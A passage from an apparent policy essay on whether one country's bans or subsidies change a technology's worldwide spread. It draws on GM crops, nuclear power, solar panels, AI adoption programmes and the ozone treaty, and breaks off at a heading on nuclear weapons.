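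The fear of losing exports may also have been exaggerated. A study using a model of the world economy, quoted in Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans* (2010), found that European import restrictions only slightly reduce what Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would gain from adopting GM crops. That result is an average over whole economies, so it can hide large individual losses. A beekeeper who sells to Germany can lose everything, and has a much stronger reason to lobby than a farmer who might gain a little from better soybeans.

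China's import rules, by contrast, pushed Brazil towards legalising GM soybeans. Brazil could have tried to become the main supplier of non-GM soybeans to Europe and other cautious buyers, but Schnepf found no price premium large enough to offset the lower cost of producing GM ones. Importers therefore have influence only if they buy enough and pay enough. Landlocked Paraguay, where illegal seed reportedly covered 69% of the soybean area, was waiting to see what Brazil did because its harvest travelled over Brazilian roads.

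### What the bans did to world output

Hansen and Wingender estimate the combined effect of all the national bans using a triple-differences design. They compare crops that have GM varieties with crops that don't, in countries that approved GM crops and countries that didn't, before and after approval.

In an invented example, wheat yields rise by 10% in two countries, while cotton yields rise by 50% in the country that approves GM cotton and by 15% in the country that bans it. Cotton yields rose by 40 points more than wheat yields in the first country and by 5 points more in the second, so the estimated effect of approval is 35 points. Comparing cotton with wheat removes anything that affects all of a country's crops, such as good weather or better roads, and comparing the two countries removes worldwide improvements in cotton.

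In data covering 120 countries, yields of the affected crops rose by about 40% within ten years of approval. The gains were largest in poor, warm countries, where pests and weeds do the most damage. In countries like the United States, only cotton yields rose clearly, although farmers there still save money on weed and pest control.

From this the paper calculates that GM crops added about $39 billion to world farm output in 2019, and that without any bans they would have added another $69 billion. The bans had therefore blocked nearly two thirds of the potential gain:

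| Crop | Fall in 2019 output without GM crops | Rise in 2019 output without bans |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% |
| Soybeans | 5% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that bans can affect the world, but $69 billion is probably too high. The calculation values the extra harvest at existing prices, which larger harvests would push down. In Barbosa and colleagues' preliminary model, GM crops lower world soybean prices by 3.6% and crop prices overall by 1.3%. The $69 billion estimate also assumes that banning countries would do as well with GM crops as similar countries that approved them. This is reasonable, since the two groups had similar farming conditions and incomes before 1996. The figure covers every country's ban, and the paper doesn't isolate Europe's share.

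Some of the lost production moved abroad through trade. Countries that approved GM crops exported more of them, partly to countries that ban growing them but allow imports. Spain feeds its livestock on GM soybeans from the Americas. The European Commission still authorises GM imports and approved a new GM maize on 29 June 2026, according to ZHAW's *Commission authorises and renews use of three safe genetically modified crops* (2026). Europe has mostly kept GM crops out of its fields but feeds large quantities of them to its farm animals. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the objection was to the plants' effect on the European countryside or to the technology itself.

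The bans have also lasted, and Hansen and Wingender observe that few countries reverse a policy once they have settled on it. The number of countries growing GM crops did not change for five years before Ghana and Kenya brought it to 31 in 2024. More countries may follow, since several African countries are launching GM maize and China increased its GM area by 79% in 2025.

### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

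In 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some newer techniques, including gene editing. Parliament approved the law on 17 June and it came into force on 16 July as Regulation 2026/1388. Most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). The old rules therefore still cover most gene-edited plants in late 2026.

The law creates two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes:

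| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Few, limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Approval | A check that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorisation, as for GM crops |
| Labelling | On seed bags, plus a public database | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No opt-out like that for category 2 | Allowed |
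| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The rules also apply to imported plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, so exporters to Europe will have less reason to avoid gene editing.

A plant cannot qualify for category 1 if its new trait is herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide, the two traits that nearly all existing GM crops have. The EU has eased its rules for other plants but kept its restrictions on the crops that caused the original dispute, 28 years after it stopped approving them. According to the futility argument, a country that falls behind will give up its ban. Europe has given up part of its ban, slowly, and without the pressure from illegal planting that Brazil faced.

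### Nuclear power: a ban that nobody can evade

A nuclear power station is very hard to hide. It is enormous, it needs cooling water and specialised fuel, hundreds of people work there, and the grid operator measures its output every hour. But how easily a technology can be copied seems to matter more for controlling it than whether it is physical. Vermeer argues that physical assets are much easier to govern than non-physical ones, yet Brazil couldn't control genetically modified seeds, which are physical and easy to copy.

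Germany first legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors closed that year, and the government set closing dates for the others, the last at the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government let the final three run past that deadline, and they shut down on 15 April 2023.

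In its nuclear phase-out, the German government had to deal with only four large companies. They fought in court over their losses and settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, but nobody operated a reactor in secret. To enforce its ban on genetically modified crops, Brazil would have had to prosecute farmers across a whole state.

### What replaced the electricity

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied Germany's closure of more than half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly data on power stations and a machine-learning model to estimate the effect of the phase-out separately from the rapid growth of wind and solar power and changes in fuel prices. They found that coal-fired power and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost output.

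Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. Their 2019 version estimated about $12 billion, so the figure is sensitive to the method, but both versions find that the costs exceed even generous estimates of the benefits from avoided accidents and waste.

The study doesn't cover the final closures. In 2023 Germany's coal-fired generation fell sharply even though the last reactors had closed, and the country became a net importer of electricity. The fall in coal shows only that other factors reduced coal use by more than the closures raised it, though supporters of the phase-out sometimes cite it as proof that coal didn't replace nuclear power. If the last three reactors had kept running, Germany would probably have burned less coal or gas, or imported less electricity.

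The effect of the 2011 decision also depends on the counterfactual. It was large compared with Merkel's extension, which would have kept some reactors running into the 2030s. By 2023 it was rather small compared with the 2002 law, which would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s anyway.

### The effect on the world

German reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010, roughly 5% of the world's nuclear electricity. No one evaded the phase-out. Leakage was probably small, at least at first, because reactors in other countries already ran most of the time and couldn't produce much more to compensate. Some electricity generation moved abroad, but probably little of it was nuclear. The phase-out therefore probably reduced world nuclear output by most of that 5% for as long as the German reactors would otherwise have operated.

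World nuclear generation nevertheless rose in 2023 and 2024, reaching about 2,670 terawatt-hours, slightly above the previous record from 2006. New reactors, most of them in China, account for much of the growth since Fukushima. China would almost certainly have built its reactors whatever Germany did, so although they offset the German closures in the world total, they are not leakage.

The longer-term effect is much less certain. Germany's decision may have encouraged other countries to turn against nuclear power, but they had all seen the same accident, and it is hard to separate the two influences.

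### Bans or building costs?

Nuclear power has also struggled where it is legal. France never banned it, yet the Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget. At those prices, few companies would build a reactor in Germany even if the law allowed it.

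Closures and bans on new construction therefore need to be considered separately. When a government closes a working reactor, the construction money is already spent and the running costs are fairly low, so the ban is responsible for most of the lost output. A ban on new reactors may have no effect for decades if nobody would have built one anyway, but it starts to matter when reactors become cheaper or electricity becomes more valuable.

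AI Impacts suspects that bans may have raised the cost of building reactors, but one country's ban would have only a modest effect. If each doubling of the total number of reactors built cuts costs by 20%, removing a country responsible for 5% of that total would raise costs elsewhere by under 2%. Several countries withdrawing together would raise them more. But French and American costs rose as builders gained experience, so nuclear costs may not follow a steady learning curve at all.

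### Reversals

Several governments have recently moved to reverse their nuclear phase-outs. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that had required reactors to close and prohibited new ones. The same year, the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new reactors, and the Italian cabinet approved a bill to bring back nuclear power after more than three decades without it.

These decisions support the prediction that restrictions eventually weaken, though Belgium's lasted 22 years. The decisions have produced little electricity so far. Belgium closed three old reactors in 2025, two of them after the repeal, because their owner had long been preparing to shut them and didn't want to keep running them. Two newer ones will run until 2035 under an earlier agreement. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, just after its parliament had made longer licences possible. A majority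 voted to restart it in an August referendum, but there were too few yes votes for the result to count.

Illegal planting and reactor closures can both be hard to undo. By 2003, some analysts thought GM soybeans had mixed so thoroughly into Brazil's harvest that the country could no longer return to conventional ones, whatever the courts decided. Germany's parliament could quickly repeal the ban on nuclear power, but the owners are dismantling the reactors, and replacements would have to be built at today's prices.

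## Countries that accelerate a technology

While Germany was closing its nuclear reactors, it was also paying people to install solar panels. The closures removed about 5% of the world's nuclear output. The payments helped make panels cheap everywhere, including in countries that had not subsidized them.

Acceleration means government action intended to make a technology spread sooner. A government can subsidise producers or buyers, buy the product itself, approve projects quickly, or recruit skilled people abroad, as France did with British textile workers. The effect on worldwide use, compared with that of a ban, depends largely on whether the extra activity makes the technology cheaper for other countries.

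### The learning curve

Output can lower cost because producers get better with practice. The formula for a learning curve is:

cost of the latest unit = cost of the first unit × *X*⁻ᵇ

Here *X* is the number of units ever made, and *b* measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so if *b* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20%. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in 1975 and $0.25 in 2025, adjusted for inflation, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026). At 20% per doubling, that fall takes about 27 doublings.

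Early doublings of capacity cost much less than later ones. Doubling from one megawatt takes one more megawatt, while doubling from a million takes a million more. A subsidy of a given size therefore lowers a technology's cost much further when the technology is young.

The traditional figure of 20% is probably unreliable as a general rule. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) concludes that it almost certainly comes from a biased sample. Costs may also fall simply because science advances over time, in which case subsidising production achieves less. The two explanations are hard to separate when output grows steadily, because experience and time then increase together. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, addressed this problem by studying the Second World War, when military needs determined how much factories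 produced. They found that experience and outside technological progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

### Solar power: German buyers and Chinese factories

Germany's Renewable Energy Act, which took effect in 2000, guaranteed producers of renewable electricity an above-market price for 20 years (Grist 2011), funded by a charge of about 15% on customers' electricity bills. The guaranteed price dropped every few years to keep pace with falling costs. A guarantee also makes borrowing cheaper, which matters because almost all the cost of solar power is upfront. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora 2026), estimates that financing costs are roughly twice as high for projects that sell at market prices as for those with long-term contracts.

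Much of the solar equipment that German customers bought was made in China. Chinese solar companies began as exporters with support from local governments, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. After the 2009 financial crisis, many European governments removed their installation subsidies, and Beijing created a domestic market to save the industry. Between 2006 and 2013, China's share of world solar cell production rose from 14% to 60% while the world market grew eighteen-fold, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020). If production kept pace with the market, output outside China still grew about eightfold, so China's factories added far more output than they displaced elsewhere.

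Chinese solar manufacturers received $17.4 billion in subsidies from 2010 to 2024, compared with $3.9 billion for manufacturers in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, according to OECD data in pv magazine (2026). This comparison understates other countries' contribution because it leaves out subsidies to buyers. The US government alone spent $5.3 billion on solar electricity subsidies in the 2013 fiscal year.

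### How much of the fall in cost the subsidies caused

Chinese cities introduced solar subsidies at different times, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues could estimate the effect by comparing each subsidised city with others that had been growing similarly but had no subsidy. Patenting rose by 64% in the subsidised cities, and revenue, exports and the number of firms rose sharply. Some of this growth came at the expense of other Chinese cities, but those cities gained more than they lost because of what the subsidised firms learned. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers attribute 40–50% of the fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2020 to the subsidies.

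Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among 15 large solar panel makers from 2010 to 2015 to estimate the effect of subsidies to buyers. Gerarden estimates that without any of these subsidies, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity even if panels had cost the same. Manufacturers would also have had less reason to improve their panels. With that effect included, the estimates are that installations would have been 78% lower and prices would have fallen only about a third as much.

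The 78% is much less certain than the 51%. Gerarden could measure only improvements in efficiency, the fraction of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, and these explain 3–32% of the fall in production costs. He assumes that subsidies sped up every other kind of cost saving by the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative".

Together, the two studies seem to explain more than the whole fall in price, since one attributes nearly half of it to China's subsidies and the other attributes two thirds to buyers' subsidies. The studies cover different periods, but the shares wouldn't have to add up to 100% even if the periods were the same. Chinese factories needed foreign customers and those customers needed cheap panels, so removing either set of subsidies could have prevented much of the fall.

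Germany accounts for 24% of the 51% loss in installations that Gerarden estimates, or about 12% of all the solar capacity installed worldwide in those years, before counting any effect on innovation. The innovation Germany induced led to additional installations, 86% of them outside the country. Germany was very successful at spreading solar power but did badly at building a lasting industry of its own, and several of its largest panel makers went bankrupt.

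Chinese subsidies may also have slowed solar innovation elsewhere. A preliminary study of company patents by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, finds that Chinese competition had a negative effect. Some of the recent fall in price also comes from a price war. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024, when the world could make more than twice as many panels as it installed. Prices may rise again once unprofitable factories close, though savings from better production methods should last.

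### Adoption by countries that paid for neither

Pakistan's homes, farms and businesses installed 27 gigawatts of solar panels in the two years to June 2025, according to *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026). Small private systems like these went from 10% to 28% of the country's electricity generation, though Pakistan had funded neither Germany's guaranteed prices nor China's factories. The systems' total capacity is uncertain because most owners don't sell power to the grid. A survey based on satellite images found 27.5 gigawatts, while the study uses an estimate of 38.

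Solar power spread in Pakistan partly because panels were cheap, but also because grid electricity prices rose by 155% in three years. WRI, an environmental research organisation, says this made the grid unaffordable for many people. The Pakistani government also exempted panels from import duties and sales taxes until mid-2025, and offered early adopters generous credit for surplus power. These measures accelerated solar power a little, but they would have achieved far less at 2005 panel prices.

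### China's reactors

China is accelerating nuclear power as well. On 31 July 2026 its cabinet approved eight more reactors, six of them of China's Hualong One design, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that the government wants to nearly double nuclear capacity to 110 gigawatts by 2030, and that the eight reactors should cost about $24 billion in total. The two Vogtle reactors together cost more than $30 billion. In November, Yicai Global's *China Takes Steps to Speed Up Third-Generation Nuclear Power Rollout* described further plans to bring in private investors, standardise technical rules and produce equipment faster.

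Foreign countries have gained much less from China's reactor construction than from its solar factories. Pakistan has bought Chinese reactors, but few other countries have. A solar panel leaves the factory finished, so its buyer benefits from what the manufacturer has learned. Much of the work on a reactor takes place on site, and an experienced Chinese construction crew doesn't make concrete work in Poland cheaper unless it goes there. A reactor buyer also needs a nuclear regulator, a large grid and financing for years of construction. Many Western governments wouldn't trust a Chinese company to build a reactor, even at a low price.

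Pakistan has imported both nuclear reactors and solar panels. The News describes nuclear power growing there through large, centrally planned projects, while households and businesses bought their own panels. Millions of buyers did this separately, without waiting for the state to negotiate a contract. The panels total 27 gigawatts and run at about 17% of capacity on average, so they produce roughly as much electricity in a year as four or five large reactors.

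### What one country can remove or add

A simple calculation compares a ban with a subsidy. Suppose that cost depends only on the world's cumulative output, which doubles every *d* years. If a country permanently removes a share *s* of that output, the rest of the world needs extra time to reach any given cost:

delay = *d* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

With *d* = 2 and *s* = 20%, the delay is 2 × log₂(1.25) = 0.64 years, or about 8 months. If a country instead raises world output by a fraction *g*, each cost level arrives earlier:

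time gained = *d* × log₂(1 + *g*)

| Change in world cumulative output, with *d* = 2 | When the world reaches a given cost |
|---|---|
| 5% lower | 2 months later |
| 20% lower | 8 months later |
| 50% lower | 2 years later |
| 20% higher | 6 months earlier |
| 100% higher | 2 years earlier |
| 300% higher | 4 years earlier |

Removing output slows a technology slightly more than adding the same amount speeds it up. If a country that produces 20% of world output stops, the other countries must increase their production by 25% to make up for the loss. A country can still have a larger effect by accelerating a technology, because its subsidies can also pay for production elsewhere, as Germany's did, while a ban can remove at most its own share. A country with 5% of world output can't delay the technology by more than two months, however strictly it enforces its ban.

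That advantage disappears for a dominant producer. China has more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity. Losing 90% of output would set the world back 6.6 years if nobody built replacement factories.

The speed of learning affects how much more buyers pay during the delay, but not how long the delay lasts. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, losing 20% of that output makes each unit about 7% more expensive. The same loss causes a longer delay when a technology grows slowly. If cumulative output doubles every 30 years, losing 5% of it causes a delay of more than two years. This assumes that experience lowers costs, which is doubtful for nuclear power.

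The full delay also builds up gradually, because a ban can't remove what the country has already produced. Two years after a country with a 20% share stops, the world has produced only 10% less than it otherwise would have, and is less than four months behind. After four years, it is nearly six months behind.

Leakage reduces the delay further. If 60% of the lost output reappears abroad, world output falls by 8% instead of 20%, and the delay shrinks from 8 months to 3. Subsidies have a similar weakness. If a government adds 20% to world output but its factories displace half that amount elsewhere, the time gained falls from about 6 months to 3.

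By contrast, feedback from price to demand makes both policies more powerful. Cheaper panels sell better, which gives manufacturers more experience and lowers the price again. Dardour and colleagues estimate that solar installation costs fall by 34% per doubling and that a 1% fall in cost raises annual installations by about 1.34%. At those rates, 1% more cumulative output lowers costs by about 0.6%, which eventually adds another 0.8% to output. That increase lowers costs again and adds a further 0.64%, and so on, for a total increase of about 5%. This feedback would extend the 8-month delay to more than three years. If costs fell by only 20% per doubling, the delay would be about 14 months.

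The three-year estimate is probably too high. Governments were subsidising solar power while its price fell, so subsidies may have caused some of the sales attributed to low prices. Costs also fall with time as well as with experience. If the two contribute equally, as in the wartime study, the basic estimate of 8 months falls to 4, and the time gained by a subsidy also halves.

### Programmes to speed up AI use

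Several governments now want their people to use AI sooner. The best international figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company adjusts anonymous data on its own products for differences in devices and internet access. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who used one all day.

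| | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 16.3% | 18.8% |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and the technology news site The Decoder. The 2026 figures for the United Arab Emirates and the world come from a Thai news report by อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The other two figures for 2026 come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

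The Emirates invested early in digital infrastructure, AI training and government use of AI. One target is to train a million learners by 2027, and a Microsoft programme there aims to reach more than 250,000 students and educators and 55,000 government employees. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in the policy it is measuring. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP. The Emirates is a rich country, so many Emiratis would probably be using AI even without a programme.

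South Korea is better evidence, because AI use there rose by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the United States. Microsoft's first explanation is government policy, including a law on AI and a national strategy committee. But AI models have also improved in Asian languages, which Microsoft thinks has helped adoption in Japan. This may have helped in South Korea too, so the extra 5 points are closer to an upper limit on the Korean programme's effect than an estimate of it.

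China's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims to get AI agents and AI-equipped devices into more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027. The usage data show little sign of its effect so far. According to tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*, China's user share doubled to about 20% after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free chatbot, but that rise began months before the plan. Microsoft's data are also less reliable for parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

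None of these programmes closely resembles Germany's solar policy. The Emirates have fewer than ten million people of working age, so a rise of nine percentage points adds under a million users to a world total of about a billion. Training civil servants in Abu Dhabi helps the Emirates but does little to make AI cheaper in Kenya.

### When public money buys little spread

Britain and France paid to develop Concorde, a supersonic airliner, but only 14 entered airline service. It used too much fuel and made too much noise, and the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land. Subsidising more aircraft wouldn't have solved those problems.

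European governments have funded wave and tidal prototypes for decades, but the world has installed only 71 megawatts since 2010. In 2025 alone, it added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity, about 7,000 times as much, according to IRENA. Dardour and colleagues cite projections that tidal power could cost about $140 per megawatt-hour, and wave power $120, once cumulative capacity reaches 2 gigawatts. Reaching 2 gigawatts would take nearly five doublings, and the electricity would still cost about three times as much as solar power did in 2025. Solar panels got through their expensive early years partly because satellite operators had few other ways to get power, but wave and tidal companies have few such customers.

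A young technology with much room to improve is a better candidate for acceleration than a mature one, especially if factories can mass-produce and ship it. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that production and innovation subsidies did more for China's solar industry than installation subsidies, and that innovation subsidies gave the best value.

### Restriction and acceleration side by side

The pairs below aren't controlled comparisons, because the countries would have differed even without their policies. Governments tend to restrict technologies that their voters distrust and accelerate those that their industries want.

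| Technology | Who restricted it | Result | Who accelerated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Britain, through export and emigration laws | Machines reached Philadelphia up to 21 years late | France, by recruiting British workers | Kept acquiring workers and machines |
| Embryonic stem cells | Italy | 1% of the field's papers | California, with state grants | Output rose quickly |
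| GM crops | European Union | 0.03% of the world's GM area | Colombia, with faster approval | Approved crops before opposition spread |
| Nuclear power | Germany | World lost about 5% of nuclear output | China | Many new reactors, few exports |
| Data centres | Singapore | Growth paused, then resumed under conditions | Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia | Rapid growth |

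## Conditions under which restrictions hold

A country acting alone can usually delay a technology by only months, because it can remove no more than its own share of world output. Some restrictions have achieved much more after spreading from a few countries to nearly all the others. Factories have almost stopped making the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer, and only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

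Seven conditions seem likely to help a restriction last:

- A chokepoint, meaning an input that few suppliers can provide and that the technology cannot do without. Officials can then watch a handful of companies instead of everyone who wants the technology. One company, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.
- Activity that is easy to detect. This deters cheating, and it also reassures each country that the others are complying.
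- A good substitute, which reduces what people give up by obeying. If the substitute costs more, the difference is a reward for evasion.
- A large market whose rules foreign producers follow so that they can sell there. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give the example of the United States, which influences aviation safety worldwide by barring airlines that don't meet its standards.
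- A norm that many countries share, so that scientists, companies and officials refuse to take part even where the law is weak.
- Penalties for countries that stay outside an agreement, which make it less profitable to host what the members prohibit.
- Little profit before the technology is complete. Maas suggests in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint is easier when a project takes a long time and has no profitable uses along the way. A government can then cancel it without ruining an existing industry.

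Norms work best where nobody has a strong reason to break them. Scientists suspended some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. The rules shaped the field for years, but the suspension was always meant to be temporary, and the scientists themselves were the most eager to end it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think professional disapproval is too weak to restrain a technology that would make a company extremely rich or shift the balance of power.

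### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the stratosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The OECD points out that emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, so a country that is the only one to ban CFCs gives its own people very little protection.

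Some countries restricted CFCs before an international treaty required it. The United States banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, and the European Community capped its production capacity. World output fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew. The preamble of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed in September 1987, mentions these earlier national and regional controls. The controls hadn't solved the problem, but they had shown that spray cans worked without CFCs and given American manufacturers a reason to want the same rules abroad.

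The treaty originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its members kept tightening it, and production for most uses had to end by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 everywhere. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes the treaty's success partly to its limits on both a country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A government therefore couldn't meet its obligations by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals.

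Developing countries had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point. From 1990, rich members also paid developing countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

### The cost of staying out

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them in January 1993. It also provided for later import bans on products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members were exempt if they met the treaty's limits and reported their data, so the restrictions penalized unrestricted CFC use rather than the refusal to sign.

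Without trade restrictions on non-members, staying out of a treaty can become more attractive as other countries join, because factories in member countries switch to more expensive methods and lose customers to factories elsewhere. Trade restrictions can reverse this. Suppose a country earns 30 million dollars a year by exporting refrigerators, and making them without CFCs would cost it 10 million more. These figures are invented and leave out the benefit of protecting the ozone layer. If members refuse its refrigerators, the country loses 30 million multiplied by the members' share of its export market. If that share is 20%, it loses 6 million but saves 10 million, so it stays out. At 50%, it would lose 15 million, so it is better off joining. Joining becomes the better choice once the members' share passes one third, and each new member raises that share for the countries still outside.

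Barrett reports that the treaty's members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have benefited the members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. According to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, negotiators later disagreed about whether they had mainly aimed to prevent this leakage or to get more countries to join.

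Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. Experts decided that this was unworkable, so members never adopted it. A trade penalty is much easier to apply when customs officers can find the banned substance in the product.

Trade penalties on non-members do not always persuade every country to join an agreement. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) also discusses the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which restricts trade with non-members. The United States has never ratified that convention and trades waste with members under separate agreements.

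### The role of substitutes

The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol ended their market for CFCs but created one for the replacements, which probably did a lot to reduce their opposition. Replacing CFCs also cost little compared with the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer.

Barrett calls these starting conditions "unusually favourable", and they make it hard to say how much the trade penalties achieved. He contrasts the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no trade penalty. The United States stayed out of Kyoto, and Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target. But fossil fuels were far harder to replace than CFCs, so the penalties alone can't explain the difference between the two treaties. A penalty severe enough to make countries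 switch from fossil fuels might also have started a trade war.

### How scientists caught illicit CFC-11

The most serious known violation of the ozone treaty involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. After production officially ended in 2010, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

*Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, explains how scientists detected new emissions of CFC-11. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites. Scientists know roughly how much of it breaks down each year, so if the total falls by less than that, new emissions must account for the difference. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from two stations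 in eastern Asia. The stations picked up plumes of polluted air, and wind models traced much of the CFC-11 to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| From 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Most CFC-11 emissions in 2008–2012 were legal, because old foam and cooling equipment leak the gas for decades. More than half of the later rise came from eastern China. Emissions of two other chemicals associated with making CFC-11 rose and fell there at about the same time, which suggests that factories were producing new gas and not just releasing old stocks.

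In 2018 EIA, an environmental campaign group, obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces that they were making foam with CFC-11. According to the trade magazine Global Insulation, EIA had contacted 25 companies and estimated that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized firms might have switched to the banned gas. The legal alternative had become scarcer, and one company representative said it cost $150 a tonne more. Although a substitute had existed for years, a modest price difference was enough to bring CFC-11 back where enforcement was lax.

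China's government investigated, and the country's plastics industry association called for a boycott of illegal foaming agents, according to a later statement by EIA. By 2019, emissions had returned to their earlier level. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) say in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that this perhaps resulted from timely reporting and action by Chinese officials and companies. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because scientists announced the unexpected emissions in May 2018, but production in eastern China seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before the announcement.

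How much CFC-11 was produced illicitly is very uncertain because most of the gas is still inside the foam. NOAA estimates that illicit production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock over six years, or 15,000 to 121,000 tonnes a year. World production was well over 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so evasion may have been anywhere from very small to a third of the old peak. Still, NOAA expects the episode to raise the chlorine in the atmosphere by less than 2.5%, and thinks the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

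Scientists could not identify where all the emissions came from, because the measuring stations don't cover every region. The University of Bristol reported that the treaty's members were expanding the network as a direct result. Five years later, the UN's weather agency warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

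The treaty still allows factories to make ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, and this exemption has become a weak point. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research finding that emissions from this production, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The treaty is working for now. Weather caused a larger ozone loss over Antarctica in 2026, but NOAA (2026) says long-term recovery is still on track.

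### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

If each programme that Maas counts belonged to a different state, about 31 to 38 states considered or began a weapons programme, and about 70% of them stopped before they had a bomb. The 70% figure overstates how well the controls stop a determined government, because some of these states did little more than study the idea.

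The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. Six countries, probably including Israel, had built a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so in the 58 years since. The spread would probably have slowed even without the treaty, because the countries with the most money and expertise built theirs first.

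### Fuel, equipment and alliances

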